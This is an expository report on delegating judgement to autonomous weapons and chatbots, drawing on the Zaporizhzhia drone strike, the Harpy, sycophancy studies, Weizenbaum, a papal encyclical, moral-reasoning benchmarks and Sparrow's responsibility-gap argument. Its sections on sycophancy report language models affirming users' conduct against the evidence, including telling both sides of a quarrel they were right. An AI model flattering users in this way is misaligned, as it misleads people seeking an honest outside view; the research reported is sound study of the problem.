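# Whether Human Judgement Can Be Delegated to Autonomous Weapons and Sycophantic Chatbots

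## What it means to hand a judgement to a machine

Delegating a judgement to a machine means letting a computer system settle a question that a person would otherwise have to settle. Some philosophers, soldiers, computer scientists and religious leaders hold that a person must make certain judgements, however capable machines become. The dispute is older than the current technology, but it has become pressing because of weapons that find and attack targets without further human action and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

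On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it came close, it picked its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, according to experts and officers interviewed for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Nobody could have confirmed or cancelled the choice, because the drone had no antenna. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of the same investigation, describes the drone as one of a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The account comes from one side in the war, but it rests on physical evidence. Ukrainian investigators read the target types and terrain images off an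 unencrypted minicomputer, and the manufacturer, Nvidia, confirmed from photographs that modules in other recovered drones were its product.

Suppose a man stops speaking to his brother after a quarrel, then types his side of the story into a chatbot and asks whether he was right. The chatbot replies that he was, and that looking after himself took courage. Such replies are common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average.

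One machine killed three people and the other produced a paragraph of text, but both settled the same type of question.

### The terms

In this report, *judgement* means deciding what to do or believe in a particular case where no rule settles the answer. An officer who knows that a fuel store is a lawful target, but sees a bus queue next to it, uses judgement to decide whether to strike now, wait or call off the attack. *Calculation* means reaching an output by a procedure that someone can specify in full or that a system can learn from data, such as working out whether a drone's battery will last the distance.

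An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Harpy, an Israeli munition built to destroy air defences, is a clear example. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes how it works in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. The crew chooses the type of target but not the specific one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) considers it the central feature of such weapons that the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck".

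The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the human operator's role and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. The primer, dated March 2026, records that states had no agreed definition, but they have since come closer to one. In September, a United Nations group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, and the group's chair explained in a session that its working description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose (United Nations transcript, 2026).

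Soldiers and lawyers also sort weapons by where the person stands in relation to "the loop", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For some guided missiles, an operator picks the target and fires, and the missile then steers itself there. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the civilian example of cruise control, which manages a car's speed until the driver takes over. With a *human out of the loop*, the machine acts unsupervised, as over Zaporizhzhia.

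The lines between in, on and out of the loop are not sharp. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given zone has an off switch, so in a sense somebody is on the loop. *Warfare* nonetheless classes it as out of the loop, together with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, because no human can monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against such weapons, likewise counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is too limited to matter. The line between in and on the loop is also unclear. *Warfare* puts a self-aiming rifle on the loop even when a person has to choose its target, whereas the Pentagon's definitions would put that rifle in the loop. Anyone who reads that a weapon "keeps a human in the loop" therefore still has to find out what the human does.

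*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to match its answer to the user's views or wishes even when this makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. The reply to the man with the brother is an example, if the brother had the better case. Researchers have measured quite different things under this name. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists agreeing with false statements, endorsing the user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting the user's politics, and failing to challenge how the user has framed a question. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

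The man's case is an example of what Cheng and colleagues call social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user himself, including his actions, point of view and self-image. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which measures it, defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the value people draw from their self-image. By this definition, a model can be sycophantic even when it contradicts the user. If he writes that he thinks he did something wrong, and the model answers that he did what was right for him, it has contradicted his stated belief but given him the answer he hoped for.

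A single answer rarely shows whether a model is being sycophantic, since the man may really have been right. It helps to ask what the same chatbot would tell the brother if he gave his side. Scoop's *Chatbot Dystopia* quotes a study in which researchers gave models both sides of a moral conflict, and in 48% of cases the models told each party that he was not wrong. At least one of those two answers must usually be mistaken. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) stresses that this tendency comes from a model's training, so the word "sycophancy" is misleading insofar as it suggests that the model wants something, as a human flatterer does.

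### Acting, recommending, believing

A machine can take over a judgement by acting on it before any person has considered the particular case. It can recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Or a person can adopt the machine's verdict as their own belief when there is no action to decide on.

The Zaporizhzhia drone acted, but people had already chosen the city, the petrol station and the kinds of object it would recognise. They left it only the last step, from "something at this petrol station" to "this tank". In the drones that both armies had been using until then, a remote pilot kept that step and the software only held the aim over what Kramer calls the "last mile". Only one step changed hands, but the change is large if that was the step at which somebody might have noticed a young woman running.

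A *decision-support system* is software that analyses information and recommends options while a person formally decides. One example is a headquarters program that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve. The chatbot resembles such a system in that it offers an opinion the user is free to ignore, but the man has no pending decision. He had already cut his brother off when he asked the chatbot whether he had been right. The answer can directly change only what he believes, which may then affect what he does later, such as whether he phones his brother at Christmas. If he accepts the verdict because the chatbot gave it, without seeing the reasons for himself, philosophers would call this *moral deference*.

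Someone who defers to a sycophantic chatbot gets back the verdict he brought to it, so he has handed over only the checking of his judgement. Cheng and colleagues note that people often ask for advice to get an outside view, but unearned agreement can look like an independent endorsement of the opinion they already held.

A machine's recommendation can also become the decision in practice, as when an officer signs whatever the program puts at the top of its list. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking is usually called *automation bias*. Defense One (2026) reported on research at the Wharton business school which found that people using language models went along with the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A system can still have a "human in the loop" after that person has stopped judging.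 For that reason, Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats people's ability to exercise judgement while working with such systems as part of the central issue.

### Three different claims

Someone who objects to handing judgement to a machine may mean that machines cannot judge well, that they must not judge even if they can do it well, or that people judge worse when they rely on them. Public statements tend to mix these claims. In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, warned of a "moral red line" in "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" and added that the risks had grown, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. These are separate objections, because a moral prohibition would still apply if the risks fell.

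The claim that machines cannot judge well is about competence, and the evidence for it comes from comparing their errors with those of people doing the same job. For a drone, that means how often it hits what it should and spares what it should, compared with a pilot or an artillery shell. For a chatbot, the 51% figure is evidence of this type. Such evidence needs an agreed standard of the right answer, which is easier to find for propane tanks than for family quarrels. Cheng and colleagues used forum readers' votes as their standard, and they acknowledge that human answers from such sources probably reflect American norms. Evidence about competence also goes out of date, because a claim that is true of one model may be false of its successor. Anyone who rests the whole case against delegation on machine error therefore has to be ready to drop it.

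The claim that machines *may* not judge is about authority, so error rates are not evidence for or against it. Even a drone that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would not affect the claim. The relevant arguments are moral and legal, and concern who must answer for a death, what a person owes to someone he is about to kill, and whether conscience can be absent from the decision. Pope Leo XIV made this type of claim in his May 2026 encyclical when he ruled out leaving decisions about lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", a phrase quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

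Only studies of people can show whether they judge worse when they lean on machines. These studies usually assign participants at random to different machines, or to none, and compare what they think and do afterwards. Experiments with chatbots have so far had mixed results. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers left people surer that they had been in the right. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral model did. The two results are compatible, since someone can grow more certain of their own conduct without thinking worse of the other person, but they rule out the idea that flattery harms every part of a judgement at once.

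Each of the three claims can be true or false regardless of the other two. A machine might judge very well and still make its users worse at judging because they stop practising, or it might judge badly and do them no harm because they have learned to ignore it. Much of the argument goes wrong by treating support for one claim as support for another. A general who shows that a drone is more accurate than a frightened nineteen-year-old with a rifle has answered the claim about competence, but not the one about authority. Similarly, a philosopher may show that only a person can bear responsibility for a killing, but that doesn't establish whether the person who signs the order is paying attention.

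### Who disputes the matter

The camps are clearest in the debate over weapons. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before they spread. According to Sari, the ICRC wants a narrower ban, covering only autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrictions on the rest.

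Defenders of human approval want to use the machines but keep a person in charge of them. War Room, a US Army War College publication, describes a version in which AI helps with high-stakes decisions but people make the final choice to use force. It quotes Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defence: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." US policy does not, however, prohibit autonomous weapons. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute for the Asia-Pacific, also keeps responsibility with the commander and treats the records that AI systems create as a way to hold commanders to account.

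Others think machines should decide more than they do now. Some of the experts in Kramer's report would even require AI in future weapons, arguing that a bomb or a shell falls without detecting what is beneath it. Sari takes the more limited position that the law allows a machine to make some of the assessments that the ICRC reserves for people, provided that a human remains answerable for them.

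Some researchers criticise sycophantic chatbots, but the chatbots stay in use mostly because people like them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, then asked which one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

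## Whether moral judgement can be reduced to calculation

In 1976, before any of the systems now in dispute existed, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* that machines should not be allowed to judge, however well they might do it. He was willing to suppose that machines would become intelligent, but thought people should still refuse to give them certain tasks.

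### Weizenbaum on therapy and war

About ten years earlier, Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that held conversations in typed text. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) describes its best-known role, a Rogerian therapist in a patient's first interview. Such a therapist mostly turns the patient's statements back into questions, which made the role easy to imitate. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and rearranged the sentence around them, so when a user mentioned her mother, it asked about her family without having any information about what a mother is. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. A group of psychiatrists wrote that a computer of this kind could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum thought he had solved a small problem and that no program could solve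 the general one, because the meaning of everyday talk depends so heavily on context. According to Angus, many readers took ELIZA for the general solution.

Weizenbaum's book also draws on the Vietnam War. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of notes on the book from the University of St Andrews, describes how some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but felt that a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum attacked the habit of mind behind this as the "imperialism of instrumental reason". He also recounts how the Pentagon's computers turned true reports of secret air raids on Cambodia into false ones, which senior officials believed because a computer had produced them.

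In these stories, the secretary, the scientists and the officials stopped judging, or stopped trusting their judgement, once a technical procedure was available. None of the machines made a judgement. *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's view that computers had merely "reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards "an ever more mechanistic image" of man. This evidence supports the claim that people judge worse when they rely on machines, but Weizenbaum's conclusion is about what machines should be allowed to do.

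Weizenbaum reached his conclusion by separating deciding from choosing. The Social Science Research Council's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that deciding is a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, while choice comes from judgement and includes non-mathematical factors such as emotion. (Pope Francis made much the same distinction with the terms reversed, telling G7 leaders in June 2024 that machines choose and only people decide.) In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that a computer can therefore produce a sentence for a burglar or a diagnosis for a patient, but he compares its verdicts to a very sophisticated way of flipping coins and concludes that computers "ought not be given such tasks". He adds that some of those verdicts might even be correct, but they would rest on grounds that no human being should accept. Front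 Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes the more general claim that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans".

According to SSRC's summary, his reason is that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. A judge who sends a man to prison for six years should have some idea of what six years mean to a person. But this reason makes what computers ought to do depend on what they cannot do, so it would no longer hold if a machine became wise.

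The comparison with coins is also less damning than Weizenbaum supposed. In December 1969 the US government held a lottery of birth dates to set the order in which it would draft men for service in Vietnam. It did so to make the draft fairer, which was a respectable reason to let a procedure without compassion settle a question of life and death. Weizenbaum could answer that people chose to use the lottery, and that nobody claimed it weighed one man's case against another's. That seems right, but it narrows his claim to procedures that replace a judgement about the individual.

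### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, makes the claim about authority again, with a different foundation. The argument runs through paragraphs 97–111 and 197–200, and in outline it has four steps:

1. Moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
2. Machines have none of these.
3. So a machine does not make moral judgements, whatever it outputs.
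4. So nobody may entrust a lethal or irreversible decision to a machine.

The last step does not follow from the others alone. A fire sprinkler makes no moral judgements either, and people rightly rely on it to put out fires. To reach the prohibition, Leo also needs the premise that a decision to kill must *be* somebody's moral judgement, not merely match what a good judge would have chosen. Most of the philosophical dispute is about that premise.

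The criterion of whether a decision is lethal or irreversible explains why he treats the weapon and the chatbot so differently. He forbids handing the decision to kill to a machine, but in paragraph 100 he only urges vigilance about chatbots. A man who has taken bad advice about his brother can still call him a month later. The criterion also applies outside war, since withdrawing life support is as final as a strike. It is less helpful when a chatbot advises someone who then does something irreversible, because a person made that decision, though perhaps with little judgement of their own.

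In paragraph 198, Leo also favours instilling sound judgement in machines, but it is hard to see what that could be if machines have no conscience. The most natural reading is that he wants their behaviour to conform to good moral standards. He can want this and still deny them the authority to kill, just as someone can train a guard dog well and still not let it decide who enters the house. On this reading, though, he cannot defend the prohibition by pointing to machines' bad behaviour, because he has allowed that the behaviour might become good.

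A few months earlier, Leo XIV (2026) had written about chatbots in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his January message for the World Day of Social Communications. He warns against treating AI as an "oracle" of all advice and calls chatbots "excessively 'affectionate'". His main worry is that people will put chatbots in the place of friends, and he asks for regulation that protects them from emotional attachment. He never mentions flattery or sycophancy as such, but one passage comes close. He describes people surrounding themselves with systems that catalogue their thoughts, "creating a world of mirrors", and so losing the chance to meet others who differ from them. A chatbot that repeats a user's own verdict on a quarrel fits that description well. On his account, this would be harmful even if the verdict were correct, because the user has not had to deal with anyone else's view.

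The second step is that machines have no conscience, responsibility or recognition of persons, and each of the three needs separate treatment. Catholic teaching defines conscience as a judgement of reason by which a *person* recognises the moral quality of a particular act, so a machine has none by definition. A reader outside that tradition will want an independent reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. That is plausible for today's models, but again the conclusion depends largely on whether moral competence does require these things.

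Whether a drone can be held responsible is an easier question, since hardly anyone thinks it can. But that leaves open whether the person who launched it can be held responsible for a death it causes, which is the question in the debate over a *responsibility gap*.

The requirement to recognise the other as a person is the most distinctive part of the argument and the hardest to apply. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no stored object type that matched the student it killed. But an artillery shell cannot recognise anyone either, and a gunner firing at a map reference may never learn who was there. If recognition means seeing the individual, requiring it would rule out most modern warfare. If it means only that someone kept in mind that people might be at the target, the crew that programmed the drone could have met the requirement before take-off.

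### Rules that need judgement to apply them

Immanuel Kant gave the classic reason for thinking that rules cannot replace judgement in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A rule is general, so anyone using it has to decide whether it covers the case in front of them. A second rule for when to apply the first would also be general, so they would have to decide whether that one applied too. Adding more rules only repeats the problem. At some point a person has to apply a rule without another rule to guide them, and Kant called the ability to do this judgement. He thought that people could sharpen it by practice but could not be taught it. A doctor, judge or statesman may know many excellent rules and still apply them badly.

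The law of war, for example, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An officer considering an attack on a fuel store with a bus queue beside it has to decide what "excessive" means in that case. If his headquarters sets a rule that five civilians are too many for a fuel store of that size, he still has to decide whether the man in overalls with a jerrycan is a civilian, and whether people who will probably board a bus in two minutes count among the five.

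The regress shows that no set of rules is ever enough, for people as much as for machines. People do somehow stop it, and nothing in Kant's reasoning establishes that only a person could. A thermostat stops it in a crude way, because a metal strip bends and turns on the heating without having to interpret "below 18 degrees". A conventional computer program does something similar, since its programmer has decided in advance what counts as a case and the machine carries that out. But when a case arises that the programmer did not foresee, the machine carries on as before, whereas an officer may notice that the rule has stopped making sense.

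Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used this line of thought to argue against autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that better sensors or software could not remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reconstructs the first of their two arguments: a weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be codified, that is, reduced to a complete list of principles; it cannot be codified; hence the weapon cannot exercise moral judgement. They base the claim that morality cannot be codified on the work of philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that for any code, however subtle, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Bellaby (2021),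 in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, likewise argues that such weapons are not full ethical agents because of the restrictions in their coding.

McDowell is probably right about written codes, but the assumption that a machine needs one is weak. Philosophical Disquisitions objected in 2015 that a machine could infer its own principles from many sample cases, and language models have since made this objection much more pressing. Nobody gives such a model a definition of cruelty. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples, and the model can then respond to cases no programmer thought of. Kant himself believed that examples sharpen judgement, and called them its "go-cart", the frame in which a small child learns to walk.

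If morality resists only the kind of code that a person could write down and consult, the codification argument does not apply to a learned model. A defender might reply that the model's trained numbers are also a code, though an unreadable one. The defender must then claim that no finite procedure can capture morality, which implies that human judgement cannot be the work of a finite procedure in the brain. That thesis is far more contentious than anything McDowell needed. Purves and colleagues accept that they could be mistaken and insist only that, if they are right, their conclusion holds for every future machine. That is fair, but it means the case against the weapon depends on an unsettled question about the mind.

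### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument from Purves and colleagues applies even if a machine always picks the right target. They ask us to imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and enlists in a just war to kill its members, but who obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Most people think something is wrong with sending him. They would also object to a policy of recruiting sociopaths who follow the rules but are unmoved by the reasons behind them. On this view, an autonomous weapon is at best like the sociopath. It has neither beliefs nor anything like them, so it cannot treat anything as a reason, and therefore cannot kill someone *because* he is a combatant who threatens others. This supplies the premise missing from Leo's argument by explaining why a result that matches good judgement might still not be enough.

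The argument supports something weaker than a ban. Purves and colleagues describe a strong reason against using such weapons for life-and-death decisions, but other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a soldier with sound moral judgement selects a wrong target 20% of the time and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. It is difficult to explain to the soldier's additional victims why his better reasons should count for more than their lives. Purves and colleagues also admit that their objection has an awkward consequence for landmines. It would apply to a mine that could tell soldiers from children, but not to an ordinary mine, because an ordinary mine doesn't choose its victims. They reply that the smarter mine could still be better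 overall.

The weapon itself may also not need to have the reasons for an attack. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against an armoured column may have excellent reasons, as he would if he ordered an air strike. This answer is more convincing the more closely his reasons fit what the weapon eventually hits, so it is less convincing if he launched the weapon into an area without knowing what was there.

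The chatbot makes the idea of right reasons easier to test. Suppose the man who fell out with his brother really was in the right, and a sycophantic chatbot tells him so. The answer is correct, but he would have got the same one if he had been in the wrong. Judging for the right reasons therefore requires, at least in part, that the verdict change when the morally relevant facts change and stay the same when only irrelevant ones do. An experiment can measure whether this happens, but not whatever else Purves and colleagues think is missing, such as the capacity to take something as a reason.

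### How language models handle moral cases

Researchers who run such experiments distinguish *moral performance*, giving acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, giving those answers because of the features that make them acceptable. The studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much moral competence the models have, largely because they measured different things.

*MoReBench* (2025), one of the largest tests of moral reasoning in language models, has 1,000 dilemmas, of which 59% ask a model to advise a person and the rest ask it to act by itself. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, such as naming a particular person the decision would affect, and weighted each one from −3 to +3. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The test scores the reasoning, not the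 verdict. When experts wrote good analyses of the same 30 cases for opposite conclusions, the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. The leading models of the time did worse than one might have expected, and neither their size nor their results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well they reasoned about the dilemmas.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test was unfair because the philosophers were asked to list everything a good analysis should cover, while the models were asked to write an essay. So Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task on 100 of the cases. The lists written by three leading models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the human lists, whereas their essays had scored between 68% and 72%. The philosophers also missed more than twice as many of the models' considerations as the models missed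 of theirs. Some of the original criteria were badly drafted as well, with 44% of the human lists breaking the benchmark's own requirement of generality. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

This is good evidence that the models can find the relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that they can use them. Even a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, captured 81.2% of the human lists, not far behind the leaders, yet its essays scored only 54.4%. The man with the brother asks whether he was right, so the essay score is more relevant to him than the list score. Zhu and Lazar also cite a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. But readers' approval is a doubtful measure of advice when models can win it by agreeing with them.

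Two other studies tested whether irrelevant material changes the models' answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) put short emotional texts or pictures, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. In dilemmas with no clear answer, the texts changed the probability of choosing a given action by between 10% and 21% on average. Answers also shifted in clear cases, where unpleasant texts made LLaMA 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely to pick the plainly better action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. However, three of the four models given the texts were small, and the effects were weaker for the fourth, GPT-4.1.

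Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used some of the same distracting texts but reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They generated 1,000 cases, added irrelevant stories, details or old chat logs, and asked eight models to name the morally relevant features with and without the additions. The number of features changed, but their content stayed much the same for all eight models. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Shaw and colleagues measured verdicts while Kilov and colleagues measured lists of features. A model may still list a man's injury as morally relevant but become less likely to favour helping him after reading about a bad smell. Stability is also a modest standard, because a model that always missed the same feature would meet it. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons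 with people to show that the models do well on the unaltered cases.

The most sceptical results concern how models weigh wrongs against each other. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who does this must be able to rank the wrongs, and that a ranking must be transitive: if *x* is at least as wrong as *y*, and *y* at least as wrong as *z*, then *x* is at least as wrong as *z*. They illustrate a failure with a model choosing among military targets. Striking A would force civilians to watch soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a holy site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, then no ranking by wrongness could have produced its choices, however sensible its justification for each.

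Researchers showed five models pairs of wrongs of seven kinds, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and measured the probability that the model would call each one worse. Each model had 12 sets of pairs, making 60 in all. A set passed the loosest test if, on every pair, the model gave at least half of the probability to the answer implied by a single ranking, and 60% of the sets passed. Only 13% passed when the threshold was raised to nine-tenths. A third test allowed a fixed mixture of several rankings, and 22% passed. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the loosest test in 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one in six.

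The 60% is more impressive than it may seem. Seven items make 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million ways of settling them are consistent with a ranking, so a model that chose by coin toss would produce a ranking about once in 400 attempts. The models' choices plainly have some order, but it shifts easily, which should worry anyone who wants to rely on them. When Wasson and colleagues presented the same pairs with the options swapped, the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Two neighbours trading places was enough to count as a change, but some changes were drastic. In one set, Grok moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least serious. Averaging all of a model's answers hid the problem, and four of the five models then appeared to share a hierarchy much like the typical human one.

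People also change their moral choices with the order and framing of a question, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge, although earlier research found that human moral judgements satisfy transitivity under suitable tests. A more important limit of their study is that it read the models' answers before any reasoning took place, and models that reason first often answer differently. Developers have also replaced most of the models in these studies. Together, the experiments suggest that language models notice what matters in a moral case about as well as trained people do, but that in 2026 they still weighed it inconsistently, at least when they answered without reasoning first. This is evidence against Purves and colleagues' first argument, since nobody had to write the moral code down, but it gives little support for handing a model an irreversible decision.

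### Mathematical proofs and research proposals

AI's recent record in other fields is extremely uneven. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in 11 days by dozens of AI agents working under one researcher. Two months later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a central statement about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. These results contradict the assumption that deep intellectual work had to remain with people.

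Models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that a model had written, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They kept the 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was very confident and saw a clear difference in quality. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. Nearly all the models were close to chance, including some of the best at practical tasks. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models did no better.

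The benchmark is small, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's lead over a coin flip is shaky. The human standard is also shaky, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

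The two records differ partly because a proof can be checked mechanically. Once someone has written it in a formal language, a simple program can confirm every step, and a model can try thousands of routes and keep the one that passes. Research proposals can't be checked this way, so Baig and colleagues had to rely on the agreement of experienced people. Moral cases are more like proposals than proofs in this respect, but that is only weak evidence that machines will go on failing at them. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap, and although a shortage of agreed answers makes it hard to show that a machine judges well, a machine could still do so.

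Closing the gap would not answer Weizenbaum or Leo either. If a model matched the best researchers on every pair, a laboratory would have good reason to let it rank proposals, because the laboratory only wants the ranking to be right. Both men think we want more than that from a judge or from someone deciding whether to kill. Their objection is about authority, so neither the proofs nor the poor scores on research proposals count for or against it. They disagree with defenders of autonomous weapons about whether a person killed in war is owed a decision by another person, even where a machine would have made fewer mistakes.

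## Whether a responsible person must make the decision

A machine that judged as well as a good soldier would still sometimes kill the wrong people, as good soldiers do. A court can try a soldier who does this. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) is the best-known statement of the view that nobody could fairly be tried for the machine's killings, and that this is reason enough not to use it. Other critics hold that people have a claim to have a human decide whether they are killed or imprisoned, even if a machine would decide correctly and no question of blame would arise.

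### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument has five steps:

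1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sends it into battle cannot fairly answer for that either.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. So no army may use such a weapon.

Respect is one of Sparrow's reasons for requiring that someone be answerable. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and why it was done. The requirement also has a practical purpose, since nobody can prosecute a war crime without a defendant. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody answerable.

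The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyer takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

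Armies prefer to hold commanders responsible for what autonomous weapons do, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But he argues that if the weapon really chooses its own targets, commanders would be punished for decisions they did not control.

Sparrow holds that punishing a machine would require making it suffer in a way that matters to us. If we discovered that the machine was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. A machine that met this condition would be a moral person. Sending it to war to spare soldiers would then defeat the purpose, because its destruction would be a death like theirs.

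Sparrow therefore thinks an autonomous weapon acts too independently for its users to be responsible for what it does, but isn't enough of a person to be responsible itself. He puts child soldiers in the same position. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had already named this problem in 2004. He called it a *responsibility gap*, meaning a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. "Fairly" matters because a state can always decide to punish the commander. Sparrow concludes that using the weapon wrongs the people it kills if nobody is held responsible for their deaths, and wrongs the commander if he is.

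The answer depends on how autonomous the weapon is. Sparrow thought in 2007 that existing weapons raised no new problem of responsibility. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he conceded that his argument probably needs a demanding notion of autonomy, and that some weapons then in development seemed to have no agency. Such weapons arguably just carry out the intentions of the people who launch them.

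In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he took a similar view of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. He was not sure the drone was fully autonomous, because people had picked the petrol station and decided that it would attack gas cylinders. Weapons such as the Harpy had long been able to do as much. He thought it was new that Russia had used such a drone, that it ran on a widely available Nvidia chip and that civilians had died. He still wants a ban, because he expects armies to hand over more targeting decisions unless people join together to stop them. He finds it hard to worry about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tank from a tractor, and easier to see something wrong with a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets.

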